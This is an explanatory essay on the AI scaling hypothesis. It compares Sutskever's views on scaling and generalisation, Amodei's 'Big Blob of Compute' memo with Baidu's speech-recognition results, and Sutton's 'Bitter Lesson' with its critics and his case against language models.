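In the 2020 interview with Fridman, as Summify summarises it, Sutskever credited the successes of the 2010s to large labelled datasets and powerful GPUs, but said that researchers had also lacked the conviction that combining these with existing methods would work. Neural networks were not new, and neither was backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the loss. But he told Patel in 2023 that the most fundamental advance of deep learning was that a big network trained with backpropagation can do a great many things.

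Conviction may have mattered less than this suggests. In the same interview, Patel asked what would have happened if Hinton, Sutskever and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed at a delay of perhaps a year, and a few years at most, since GPUs would have kept improving and somebody would have tried. That is close to Moravec's view that cheap computing lets people discover what works. Sutskever extended the argument to data. Smaller transistors made personal computers cheap, people connected them, and the internet filled with text. Moravec had left the supply of training data out of his forecasts, but on Sutskever's account it came from the same fall in prices.

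### From labels to prediction

Training on internet text removed the need for labels, but it was unclear whether a model that learns to predict what people write could ever do better than people. Sutskever argued in 2023 that it could. He said that to predict the next token well, a model has to capture whatever produced the text, including the writer's thoughts and feelings. He thought a model that understood enough of this could extrapolate what a person of exceptional insight would say, even if no such person existed. He expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree" but not indefinitely.

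He already saw limits to the approach, and told Patel that the data would run out one day. He said the existing paradigm would go very far but was probably not the exact form that human-level AI would take. Like Amodei, he warned that a lower loss does not translate simply into abilities such as reasoning. He said that if AI had created little economic value by 2030, the reason would be that the models had turned out to be unreliable, though he thought this unlikely.

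### The age of research

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that says it will build nothing except a safe superintelligence. In November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*, he gave Patel his most detailed account of the state of the field. He said that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that more data and compute in a bigger network would give a better model, while research might yield nothing. But pretraining data was finite, and the scale was already enormous. He said another hundredfold increase would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

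His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they need far more examples and carry over less of what they learn to new situations. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when told about the second, brings back the first. Yet the same models do well on hard tests. He suspected that companies, without quite intending to, were choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resembled the tests.

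Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. The comparison doesn't establish much because, as Sutskever himself said, a model's pretraining has no clear human equivalent. Some of the human advantage may come from evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to prepare us for seeing and moving. (Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning.) Sutskever replied that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them from few examples and make fewer odd mistakes than models do. He concluded that people probably have a better learning method.

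This argument is stronger than the one about the two students, but evolution could still have supplied general abilities that mathematics happens to use. Sutskever himself raised another difficulty, which is that neurons may do more computing than we think. If so, part of the human advantage would be plain computing power, and Moravec's estimate for the brain would be too low. Sutskever's earlier argument about ten layers would also be weaker, because it treats a neuron as roughly equal to one simple unit.

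He would not say what the better method was, but he discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a value function would give the model a similar early signal. But Sutskever said that anything done with a value function can also be done without one, only more slowly, so this is not the missing principle.

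Sutskever expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", and he thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Two days after the first reports of the interview, he restated his position on X, writing that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The second version is harder to test than the first. Models kept improving in the following year, which fits the restatement but is little evidence about whether anything is missing.

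### How much did he change his mind?

Sutskever's periods are only approximate. A year before the interview, he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* reports that he said at the same time that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* quotes him as also saying that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

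The saying that Amodei remembered is compatible with all this. It means that networks will learn if they have enough data and nothing gets in the way, but it does not cover how little data they will need or how far the learning will carry. Sutskever still believes that networks will learn under those conditions. When Patel suggested in 2025 that a useful value function might be too hard to learn, Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he rejected the idea that scaling up the existing recipe is enough, which he had already doubted in 2023, before the supposed end of the age of scaling.

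Sutskever's one real change of view concerned unreliability. In 2023 he considered it an unlikely reason for disappointment, but by 2025 he regarded poor generalisation, which causes much of it, as a fundamental flaw. His position now resembles what Gwern calls the weak scaling hypothesis more than the strong one. Amodei took Sutskever's remark as a sign that known methods would be enough, and the two now disagree on that point.

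To support his case for research, Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. Testing new ideas therefore takes some compute, but perhaps not the largest amount available. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small experiment can suggest that an idea is good without showing that it will still work at a thousand times the scale.

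He also has a financial interest in the answer. SSI had raised $3 billion at the time of the interview, and Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. If more compute were enough, SSI would have little chance against its larger rivals. Amodei has the opposite interest, because Anthropic has to persuade investors that enormous training runs are worth funding. Neither man's interest shows that he is wrong, and Sutskever had doubts about the existing paradigm before SSI existed. But he has published nothing that would let outsiders check his alternative.

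In July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia that would increase its compute tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement by NVIDIA (2026). This fits his earlier comment to Patel that ideas come first and large amounts of compute then help build the best system. Nvidia invested after a rare look at the research, and eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the reported amount at $5 billion. Nvidia's endorsement carries limited weight because it sells the chips SSI will use. By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion and had released no notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that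 the company might soon show its first product.

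## Amodei's 2017 memo, the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis"

Dario Amodei set out his version of the scaling hypothesis at OpenAI, in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published it, so outsiders know it mainly from what he has said about it since. He gave the fullest account in his February 2026 interview with Patel, where he listed seven factors that decide how well an AI system learns. He and his colleagues at Baidu had published some of the evidence behind the memo in 2015.

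### Speech recognition at Baidu

Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014 with a background in biology. Big Technology (2025) reports that the team did not know what to do with his application until team member Greg Diamos read code he had written at Stanford. Amodei thinks he was lucky in his assignment. He told Patel in 2023 that a postdoctoral researcher has to produce an idea that looks clever and new, whereas he only had to make the recogniser work and could try the simplest things first. He added layers and trained for longer. He also watched how soon a network began to overfit (memorise its examples), and tried adding new recordings and repeating each one less often.

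Some of the results are in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), which lists Amodei first because its 34 authors are in alphabetical order. The paper describes a recurrent network, a relative of the LSTMs used for translation, that turns sound directly into letters. The team trained one design with 68 million parameters on random portions of their 12,000 hours of transcribed English, then measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong.

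| Hours of training speech | Error, ordinary recordings (%) | Error, noisy recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

The paper describes this as a power law, with the error falling by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in data, but the fit is loose. On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53 percent and the next by 39 percent. Extending the first step would have given a forecast of 6.5 percent error at 12,000 hours. The network stayed the same size throughout, so it may have become too small for the data, as one would expect from Amodei's later comparison with chemical reagents.

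With all the data available, enlarging the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters also lowered the error on ordinary recordings, from 10.59 to 7.78 percent. Almost the same design worked for Mandarin, with Chinese characters in place of letters. Each of these runs needed somewhat more than 10¹⁹ operations.

Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he did not measure things precisely then and had only an informal sense that more data, compute and training gave better results. The paper reports more measurements than this suggests, but a handful of data and model sizes can show a trend without providing a formula for planning a much larger run.

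One reviewer for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, found the work very interesting but said it offered "very little in terms of novelty". This was a reasonable judgement of the techniques, since the team had mostly combined and enlarged what already existed. The review also illustrates Amodei's point about academic incentives. Diamos told Big Technology that the link between scale and performance was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life, and it consisted of getting more out of known methods.

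### From speech to language

After ten months at Google, Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. He says he saw the same pattern there in Dota and robotics, although he gives no figures for either in his interviews. He told Patel that most researchers focused on the problem they were working on and did not compare one field with another.

Others at OpenAI had also come to think that compute was decisive. In August 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top Dota 2 player at a competition in Seattle. Testifying years later in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said the win had started a discussion about creating a for-profit company to raise more money. According to the radio station AM 870 The Answer, he told the jury that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer".

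Amodei still lacked a task with enough data to justify a very big computer. Alec Radford's work on GPT-1 at OpenAI convinced him that language was that task. GPT-1 learned to predict text, and with a little further training it could also handle logic tests and other tasks that nobody had built it for. Amodei described such a model to Patel as "sort of halfway to everywhere". Trillions of words were available, and the models of the time needed only one to eight GPUs, so they could be made much larger.

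### The seven factors

Raw compute is the first item on the list Amodei gave Patel in 2026. Each adjustment of the weights takes arithmetic, so a developer without enough compute must settle for a small network or a short training run. More compute also lets researchers learn from their mistakes sooner. At Baidu, a training run that would have taken three to six weeks on one GPU took three to five days on 8 or 16, so the team could test far more designs in a year.

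The next factor is the quantity of data. With too little, a large network merely memorises its examples. The Baidu system got more than half the words wrong in noisy recordings after training on 120 hours of speech, and fewer than one in seven after 12,000 hours.

The third factor is the quality and breadth of the data. Some of Baidu's transcripts did not match their recordings, so the team trained a simple filter to discard bad examples. This lowered the error in the English transcripts from 17 to 5 percent and kept more than half of the material. The team also suspected that variety in speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours, but lacked the labels to test this.

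Amodei illustrates breadth with the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 trained on about a billion words of literary text, and improvement on that text did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and began to generalise. GPT-2 was also about ten times larger, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from breadth.

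The fourth factor is the length of training. A network trained too briefly has not learned all it could from its data, and one that goes over a small dataset too many times starts to memorise it. The Baidu team allowed up to 20 passes through the data but usually stopped earlier, based on the error on held-out recordings. Amodei thinks the length of training matters in reinforcement learning too. He cited other companies' reports that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. The gains must eventually shrink, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

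The list Amodei gave omits model size, but the other factors imply it. Once a developer has chosen the compute, the amount of data and the number of passes over it, only one model size uses up that compute.

Fifth, Amodei wants an objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning one that keeps teaching the model something however good it becomes. Transcribing clear speech does not qualify, because the Baidu system already made fewer errors than paid human transcribers on three of four test sets of people reading aloud, and the team suspected that little room for improvement remained. Predicting text leaves much more room. Suppose that in a story Mary puts an object in a room and leaves, and Chuck takes it away while she is gone. To predict what Mary will do when she returns, a model has to keep track of what she believes as well as where the object is.

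Rewards can also be open-ended. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. It surpassed human level without learning from any human games. But it learned only Go, so an open-ended objective is of limited use if the training experience is narrow.

The choice of objective also affects what a model will not learn from scale. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next word teaches a model facts but does not determine its values, so he did not expect good values to emerge from making models larger.

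The sixth and seventh factors concern normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network in a range where training works. They help prevent the vanishing and exploding signals that troubled early deep networks. Baidu used batch normalisation, which takes each unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a scale and offset learned in training. If the values in one layer have drifted to around 500 and those in another to around 0.02, this brings both to a similar range, so one step size can suit both layers.

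The Baidu team tested this on networks that all had 38 million parameters but different numbers of recurrent layers.

| Recurrent layers | Error without normalisation (%) | Error with normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.55 | 14.40 |
| 3 | 11.61 | 10.56 |
| 5 | 10.77 | 9.78 |
| 7 | 10.83 | 9.52 |

Going from five layers to seven reduced the error only with normalisation. Without it, a researcher might have concluded that depth had stopped helping. The seven-layer network without normalisation also did slightly worse than the five-layer one on the training recordings, so the problem was in the training itself rather than memorisation. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that numerical problems had made progress appear to level off in the past, until researchers found the cause.

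### Compute is not enough by itself

According to the memo's list, more compute helps if the data are plentiful and varied, the training run is long enough, the objective has a high ceiling and training stays numerically stable. This is a narrower claim than the title, which suggests that compute alone is enough. Robotics in 2017 lacked the data, so on Amodei's view its slow progress was not evidence against scaling.

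In 2026 Amodei summarised his view as being that cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much, but his own paper from Baidu only partly supports this. He and his colleagues named the design of the network as a crucial component alongside data and compute, and wrote that a simple network with one recurrent layer cannot exploit thousands of hours of speech. In the table above, replacing one plain recurrent layer with seven normalised ones cut the error by 30 percent with no increase in parameters. That is about as much as the improvement in the separate test of size, where a network more than five times larger had an error 27 percent lower.

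Amodei could reply that extra layers and normalisation contain no knowledge of speech and only allow a network to use its data and compute. That distinction is fair, but if every successful invention counts as the removal of an obstacle, no invention can count against the hypothesis. The transformer is the hardest case. Amodei told Patel that older recurrent networks would improve along a different slope because they cannot look far back in a text as transformers can. None of the seven factors obviously covers this difference, although the transformer made large language models practical.

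Failures pose a similar difficulty. Amodei told Patel that if bigger models stopped improving whatever the architecture, he would blame next-word prediction for neglecting rare but important tokens and turn to some form of reinforcement learning. Such a stall would be a serious failure of pretraining, but under the memo it could count as a poor choice of objective, the fifth factor.

Amodei recalls that some researchers in 2017 were working on reasoning as a separate problem from language. The memo implies that reasoning needs no special component, which would be wrong if developers supplied everything on the list and the resulting systems still could not reason. Otherwise, the list is most useful for diagnosing why a model has stopped improving. A team can check its data, objective and numerical stability before looking for a new theory of intelligence.

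The memo gives no proportions, however. Amodei told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3 in 2020, he thought it had captured most of the essence of language, and he wondered whether the best next step was to do as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. He was then surprised by how much more could be gained from pretraining. More reinforcement learning and more pretraining were equally consistent with the memo, so he could not have used it to decide how to divide his budget.

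### When he wrote it, and how sure he was

Amodei dates the memo to 2017 and says GPT-1 had just come out, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. The two statements fit only if he meant results inside the company, and he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he first saw GPT-1's results in 2017. GPT-1 is a transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in June 2017, so a memo written after those results can hardly be older than the second half of that year. Amodei also said that Sutton's essay came a couple of years after the memo, which suits late 2017 better than the summer of 2018, only nine months before the essay.

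Amodei's memory of the period is not exact. He mentioned AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, among the projects of the time, but DeepMind did not unveil it until January 2019. He most likely wrote the memo in late 2017, though the first half of 2018 is possible.

His accounts of his own confidence vary more. He told Patel in 2023 that he formed his view gradually from 2014 to 2017, and he gave Fridman the same period for when he "really got conviction". In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, also from about 2023, he said the decisive moment was GPT-2 in 2019. Given five English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 would try to translate a sixth. The translation was terrible, hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary, but he took it as the start of something with no obvious limit. In 2026, however, he said he had been only about 50 percent confident in 2019.

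These statements may refer to different claims. He may have been convinced by 2017 that bigger models would keep improving, but still unsure two years later whether they would reach human level. This is unclear from the interviews, and outsiders cannot check which claim was in the memo without its text.

The same problem affects his statement to Patel that he still holds the hypothesis and has seen little that conflicts with it. He said only that he thinks he listed seven factors, and he illustrated the fifth with rewards for mathematics and coding, which are typical of recent training. The original may have been as he remembers it, but readers can't give the prediction full credit without comparing its wording with what happened, and they have only a summary from about eight years later.

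### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 Amodei did publish a related argument, "AI and Compute," on OpenAI's website with his colleague Danny Hernandez. They estimated how much compute was used to train well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only six- or sevenfold.

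A doubling every 3.4 months is more than an elevenfold increase a year. Chips were improving far more slowly, so the growth came mainly from developers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The post measured the compute used in training, not how much better the systems became, so it supports the memo only indirectly. It also named algorithmic innovation as one of three drivers of progress, along with data and compute. Amodei gave a16z the same three when asked about future bottlenecks. Both statements leave more room for new methods than his 2026 summary of the memo does.

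The trend soon slowed. GPT-3 appeared about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and, by OpenAI's estimates, used roughly twice as much compute. At the 2018 rate, the largest training run by then would have used several hundred times as much. Part of the gap arises because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its day. The research group Epoch AI, which has compiled data on many more systems, later estimated that the compute behind leading models had grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. Over five years, that rate gives an increase of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 times, compared with about 200,000 times at the 2018 rate.

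This kind of growth depends on spending. Amodei told a16z that the money going into AI was the biggest factor in the improvements he expected. That money has not run out so far. Hutcheson (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion for Epoch AI in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

None of this counts against the memo, which as far as anyone knows contained no dates. But a reader who used the 3.4-month doubling to predict when human-level AI would arrive would have expected the necessary compute years too early.

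### How close is it to the Bitter Lesson?

Amodei told Patel that the hypothesis in Sutton's essay was "basically the same" as his. Both expect general methods that use more computation to beat clever special-purpose ones. They differ more on what is necessary. Two of Amodei's seven factors concern data, which Sutton mentions only in passing, and Amodei also specifies what kind of objective will work and what numerical problems can arise. Amodei was writing for colleagues who had to decide what to build next, while Sutton was drawing a lesson from seventy years of research.

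The difference in emphasis became important with language models. Amodei's list suits a system that learns by predicting trillions of words written by people, because such text is plentiful and broad and comes with a built-in objective. Sutton does not accept that these models are the right thing to scale. Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei, arguing that a machine with the core of human learning would not need specially built training environments to use Excel or a web browser. Amodei agreed that it was a puzzle why models need so much more training than people, but guessed that it would not matter.

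## Sutton's Bitter Lesson, and his verdict on language models

Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for that work. He posted "The Bitter Lesson", an essay of just over a thousand words with no equations, on 13 March 2019. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said he had written versions of it at least a year earlier and given a talk on the subject, so his first drafts and Amodei's memo may be only months apart. He attributed the essay to decades of watching researchers try to build intelligence out of hand-written symbols and rules, not to any recent result.

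### Why cheap computation favours general methods

Sutton begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add knowledge about the problem, such as a chess master's rules of thumb. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it do better. Programs that depend on expert knowledge stop improving and can even hold up further progress.

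A researcher could in principle combine the two approaches, but Sutton thinks this seldom works. One reason is that researchers who give time and loyalty to one approach have less for the other. Another is that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. His argument depends heavily on this second reason, as the invented numbers in the table show. They give the loss of three programs, one with no built-in knowledge and two that start with expert knowledge worth a tenfold increase in compute.

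| Compute (relative) | No built-in knowledge | Knowledge that gets in the way later | Knowledge that keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 2.31 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.97 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 1.67 | 1.31 |

Suppose built-in knowledge slows the expert program's improvement, so that each tenfold increase in compute cuts its loss by 15 percent instead of 20. The general program then overtakes it at about 4,800 times the starting compute. That takes 24 years if compute doubles every two years, and less than four if it grows tenfold a year. If the knowledge keeps its value, the general program never catches up. It can only beat an expert program from some years earlier running on an old computer. To establish his conclusion, Sutton therefore needs historical evidence that built-in knowledge gets in the way, as well as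 cheaper computation.

Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. Search tries many possibilities and compares the results, and learning adjusts a program using data or experience. He also advises researchers to stop looking for simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry to build into their programs. He argues that the world is too complicated for that, and that they should build in only methods that let a program discover such things itself.

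### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 with what Sutton calls massive, deep search. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess were dismayed, and complained that brute force was not a general strategy. But Deep Blue also relied on a lot of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who calls himself a non-expert on AI, points out in his notes on the essay that the program judged positions by roughly 8,000 features. One of them gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn of its own color, if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match. Other features came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost.

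Nielsen therefore describes Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without hand-designed features, supports Sutton much better, but it came twenty years later. Nielsen guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten any system built on AlphaZero's approach.

Go followed the same course about two decades after chess. Researchers first used human knowledge and the special features of the game to avoid searching, and Sutton says these efforts proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. The successful programs also learned a value function by self-play, which was an old method. Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's much earlier backgammon program, with an additional innovation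 in the search. This is probably the clearest case of an old idea that needed more computing power.

In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. This statistical approach needed much more computation, but it won, and over the following decades it took over most of language processing. Deep learning then relied even less on human knowledge. Amodei's recogniser at Baidu, for example, turned sound directly into letters.

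Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solids such as cylinders, or patterns that researchers had defined by hand. Sutton writes that modern networks have discarded all this and "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". His critics noticed that this concedes a role for human knowledge, because convolution is itself a human idea about pictures.

### A comparison without a formula or a date

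Sutton compares two ways of doing research and predicts which will win. He gives no formula for how performance grows and no timeframe more specific than "in the long run". Nielsen objects that this phrase could mean five years or a hundred, so the prediction does not help anyone decide what to work on for the next decade.

The essay also does not claim that existing methods are enough for human-level AI. Sutton wants programs that can discover things as people do, and perhaps nobody has yet found the learning method this requires. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that the field needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they improve with computation. So a reader can accept the whole essay and still reject the scaling hypothesis, which is roughly Sutton's own position. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after human-level AI, Sutton called it an observation about seventy years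 of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

### Human design comes back in

About a week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. His first example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so what it learns about a cat in one corner also works in the others. Its designers supplied the assumption that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude. Sebastian Ruder agreed with Sutton to some extent in *The Bitter Lesson, How to Write X, ML Events in 2019*, but he also named convolutional networks as perhaps the most notable success of built-in knowledge.

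A year later, researchers managed without convolution. Lydia Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, describes the Vision Transformer of 2020, which cuts a picture into patches and lets all of them exchange information. Its design has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most. It matched or beat the best existing systems after training on more than 300 million images, about 250 times as many as AlexNet had. So scale could replace this piece of human knowledge, but doing so took a great deal of data.

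Physics provides harder cases, because some of its symmetries are exact. A network is equivariant under rotation if turning the input turns the output in the same way. A designer can build this property in, or train an ordinary network on many rotated copies of each example, which is called data augmentation. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless without built-in symmetries. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

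Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this directly. They trained transformers with and without built-in symmetry to predict how rigid bodies interact, varying model size, training length and amount of data. The symmetric networks learned more from each example, though data augmentation closed that gap if the ordinary networks trained for long enough. Loss followed a power law in compute, and the symmetric networks did better at every compute budget tested. Over that range, built-in symmetry seems to remain useful as compute grows. The best split of the budget between model size and training time also differed between the two kinds of network, so using the same split for both would have made the comparison unfair.

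The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reports, however, that relaxing or dropping built-in symmetries has become common in practice, especially for modelling molecules, and that some recent work suggests exact symmetry can hinder improvement as data grow. It also notes that in large industrial projects the main bottleneck is often the time people spend developing and debugging models. That supports Sutton's point about complexity, since a symmetry that saves computation may still not be worth including if it makes the program harder to work on.

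The transformer is also a human design, not a product of search. Sutton can accept this because his objection is to built-in knowledge of the subject matter. The distinction needs a test, or every successful design will be called a general method. A reasonable test is whether the same design works in fields its inventors did not have in mind. The transformer was designed for translation and is now used for pictures and the physics of colliding bodies, while Deep Blue's rule about rooks is useless outside chess. Convolution falls in between, because it works for pictures and sound but relies on nearby things belonging together.

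### Labels, data and the electricity bill

Brooks also argued that people put knowledge into the training data. He mentioned an image-recognition network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour in changing light. Sutton's supporters might answer that more labelled pictures would fix the error. Brooks called that "sleight of hand", because people would have to collect and label the pictures. He also thought that something must be missing from a method that needs billions of examples where a person may need a handful.

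Floris den Hengst, another early critic, thought Sutton undervalued data. Good datasets may be as important as compute, and for some tasks the supply of data has natural limits. Even methods that learn without labels need carefully chosen data to test them. Max Welling, a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam who had worked on networks with built-in symmetries, published a response in April 2019. He also discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute on the TWIML AI podcast. Data and assumptions can stand in for each other. Many explanations fit a small set of examples equally well, and built-in knowledge helps a program choose between them until it has enough examples to choose from the data alone. Chess and Go, Sutton's two games, are unusual because a program can generate as many examples as it has the computing power to play.

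Brooks had practical objections too. Some computer architects told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. Training already cost more than most universities could afford. Nielsen accepted that Moore's law would slow but guessed that the price of computation might fall another millionfold over several decades. Compute for the largest models has grown much faster than its price has fallen, because companies spent more. Sutton did not anticipate this in his essay. The increased spending supports Brooks's warning about cost more than his doubts about progress.

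Nielsen's last objection is to Sutton's choice of examples. Nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system, and better algorithms have improved the factoring of whole numbers far more than faster chips have. If a defender replies that these problems are not AI, Nielsen thinks the lesson becomes true by definition, because "AI" would then mean the problems on which human understanding has failed. He treats the lesson as a useful rule of thumb, which seems right for most of Sutton's examples, where experts know a great deal but cannot write it down exactly.

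### Sutton on language models

Sutton does not think the essay justifies ever larger language models, though many people in AI read it that way. He told Patel in 2025 that reinforcement learning is about working out what to do, whereas language models mimic people. In his view, a model trained on text can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world. Patel replied that predicting trillions of words requires some model of the world. Sutton answered that the people who wrote the words had such a model, and that copying them was different from having one.

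His second complaint is that language models have no goal. He likes McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He does not count next-token prediction as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing outside the model. Without a goal, he argued, no answer is right or wrong. Patel had suggested that imitation could give a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning to improve. Sutton rejected this, saying that a starting belief has to be about something that experience can check.

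This objection is weaker against models trained with reinforcement learning, because they either reach a goal or fail to. Patel pointed to the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that these had the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics a special case because its rules are known in advance, as in a game, while an agent in the physical world has to find out what its actions lead to. By this reasoning, even very strong results in mathematics would not count against his view. Software is harder to dismiss as a special case, since a program either runs or fails on a real computer, and he did not discuss it in the same detail.

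Sutton also denies that imitation plays much part in natural learning. He argues that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone supplying the correct muscle movements, and that squirrels learn without going to school. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That is a guess about which parts of intelligence are hard, and Patel could reply that only humans have made semiconductors.

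Sutton's most frequent complaint about language models is that they stop learning when their developers release them. People can add information to a model's context, but its weights stay the same. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have founded a company together called Oak Lab, defend what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, in large part because it contains other agents, so no amount of advance training can cover it. An agent therefore has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. An assistant, for instance, must learn the habits of its particular employer. Javed told Sequoia Capital about people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, changing a way of walking that had worked for decades.

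Current networks are bad at this. Updating all the weights on one new example damages what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes two remedies. The first is to have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that only the relevant weights change much. The second is to keep adding units with random weights, because ordinary training makes the units less varied than they were at the start. An algorithm called continual backprop adds units in this way.

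Sutton set out a larger design in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He calls it OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent notices a feature of its experience and sets itself the problem of bringing it about, much as a baby tries to make a toy repeat a sound. The solution is an option, a learned way of behaving, and the agent then learns what usually follows from using it. With many options, it can plan in large steps as well as small ones. Sutton thinks the core of the system might fit on about five pages of code. He also admitted that reliable continual learning does not exist yet, after forty years of needing it, and that this is the main reason he has no large-scale examples to show.

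### Does human text obey the lesson or break it?

The essay warns researchers against building in their own knowledge of a problem. Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that this warning leaves a large loophole for knowledge that enters through the training data. Language models are consistent with the lesson if only hand-written rules count as built-in knowledge, because nobody programs them with grammar, but they may be its most extreme violation if the text they are trained on counts too.

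Sutton says language models are both a way to use more computation and a way to build in human knowledge. Training on internet text let developers use far more computation than before, which fits the lesson. But he told Patel that adding more human knowledge keeps making the models better and "feels good", just as adding expert rules once did. The supply of text is finite, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. If they do, he would count language models as another case where human knowledge helped at first and later held the field back.

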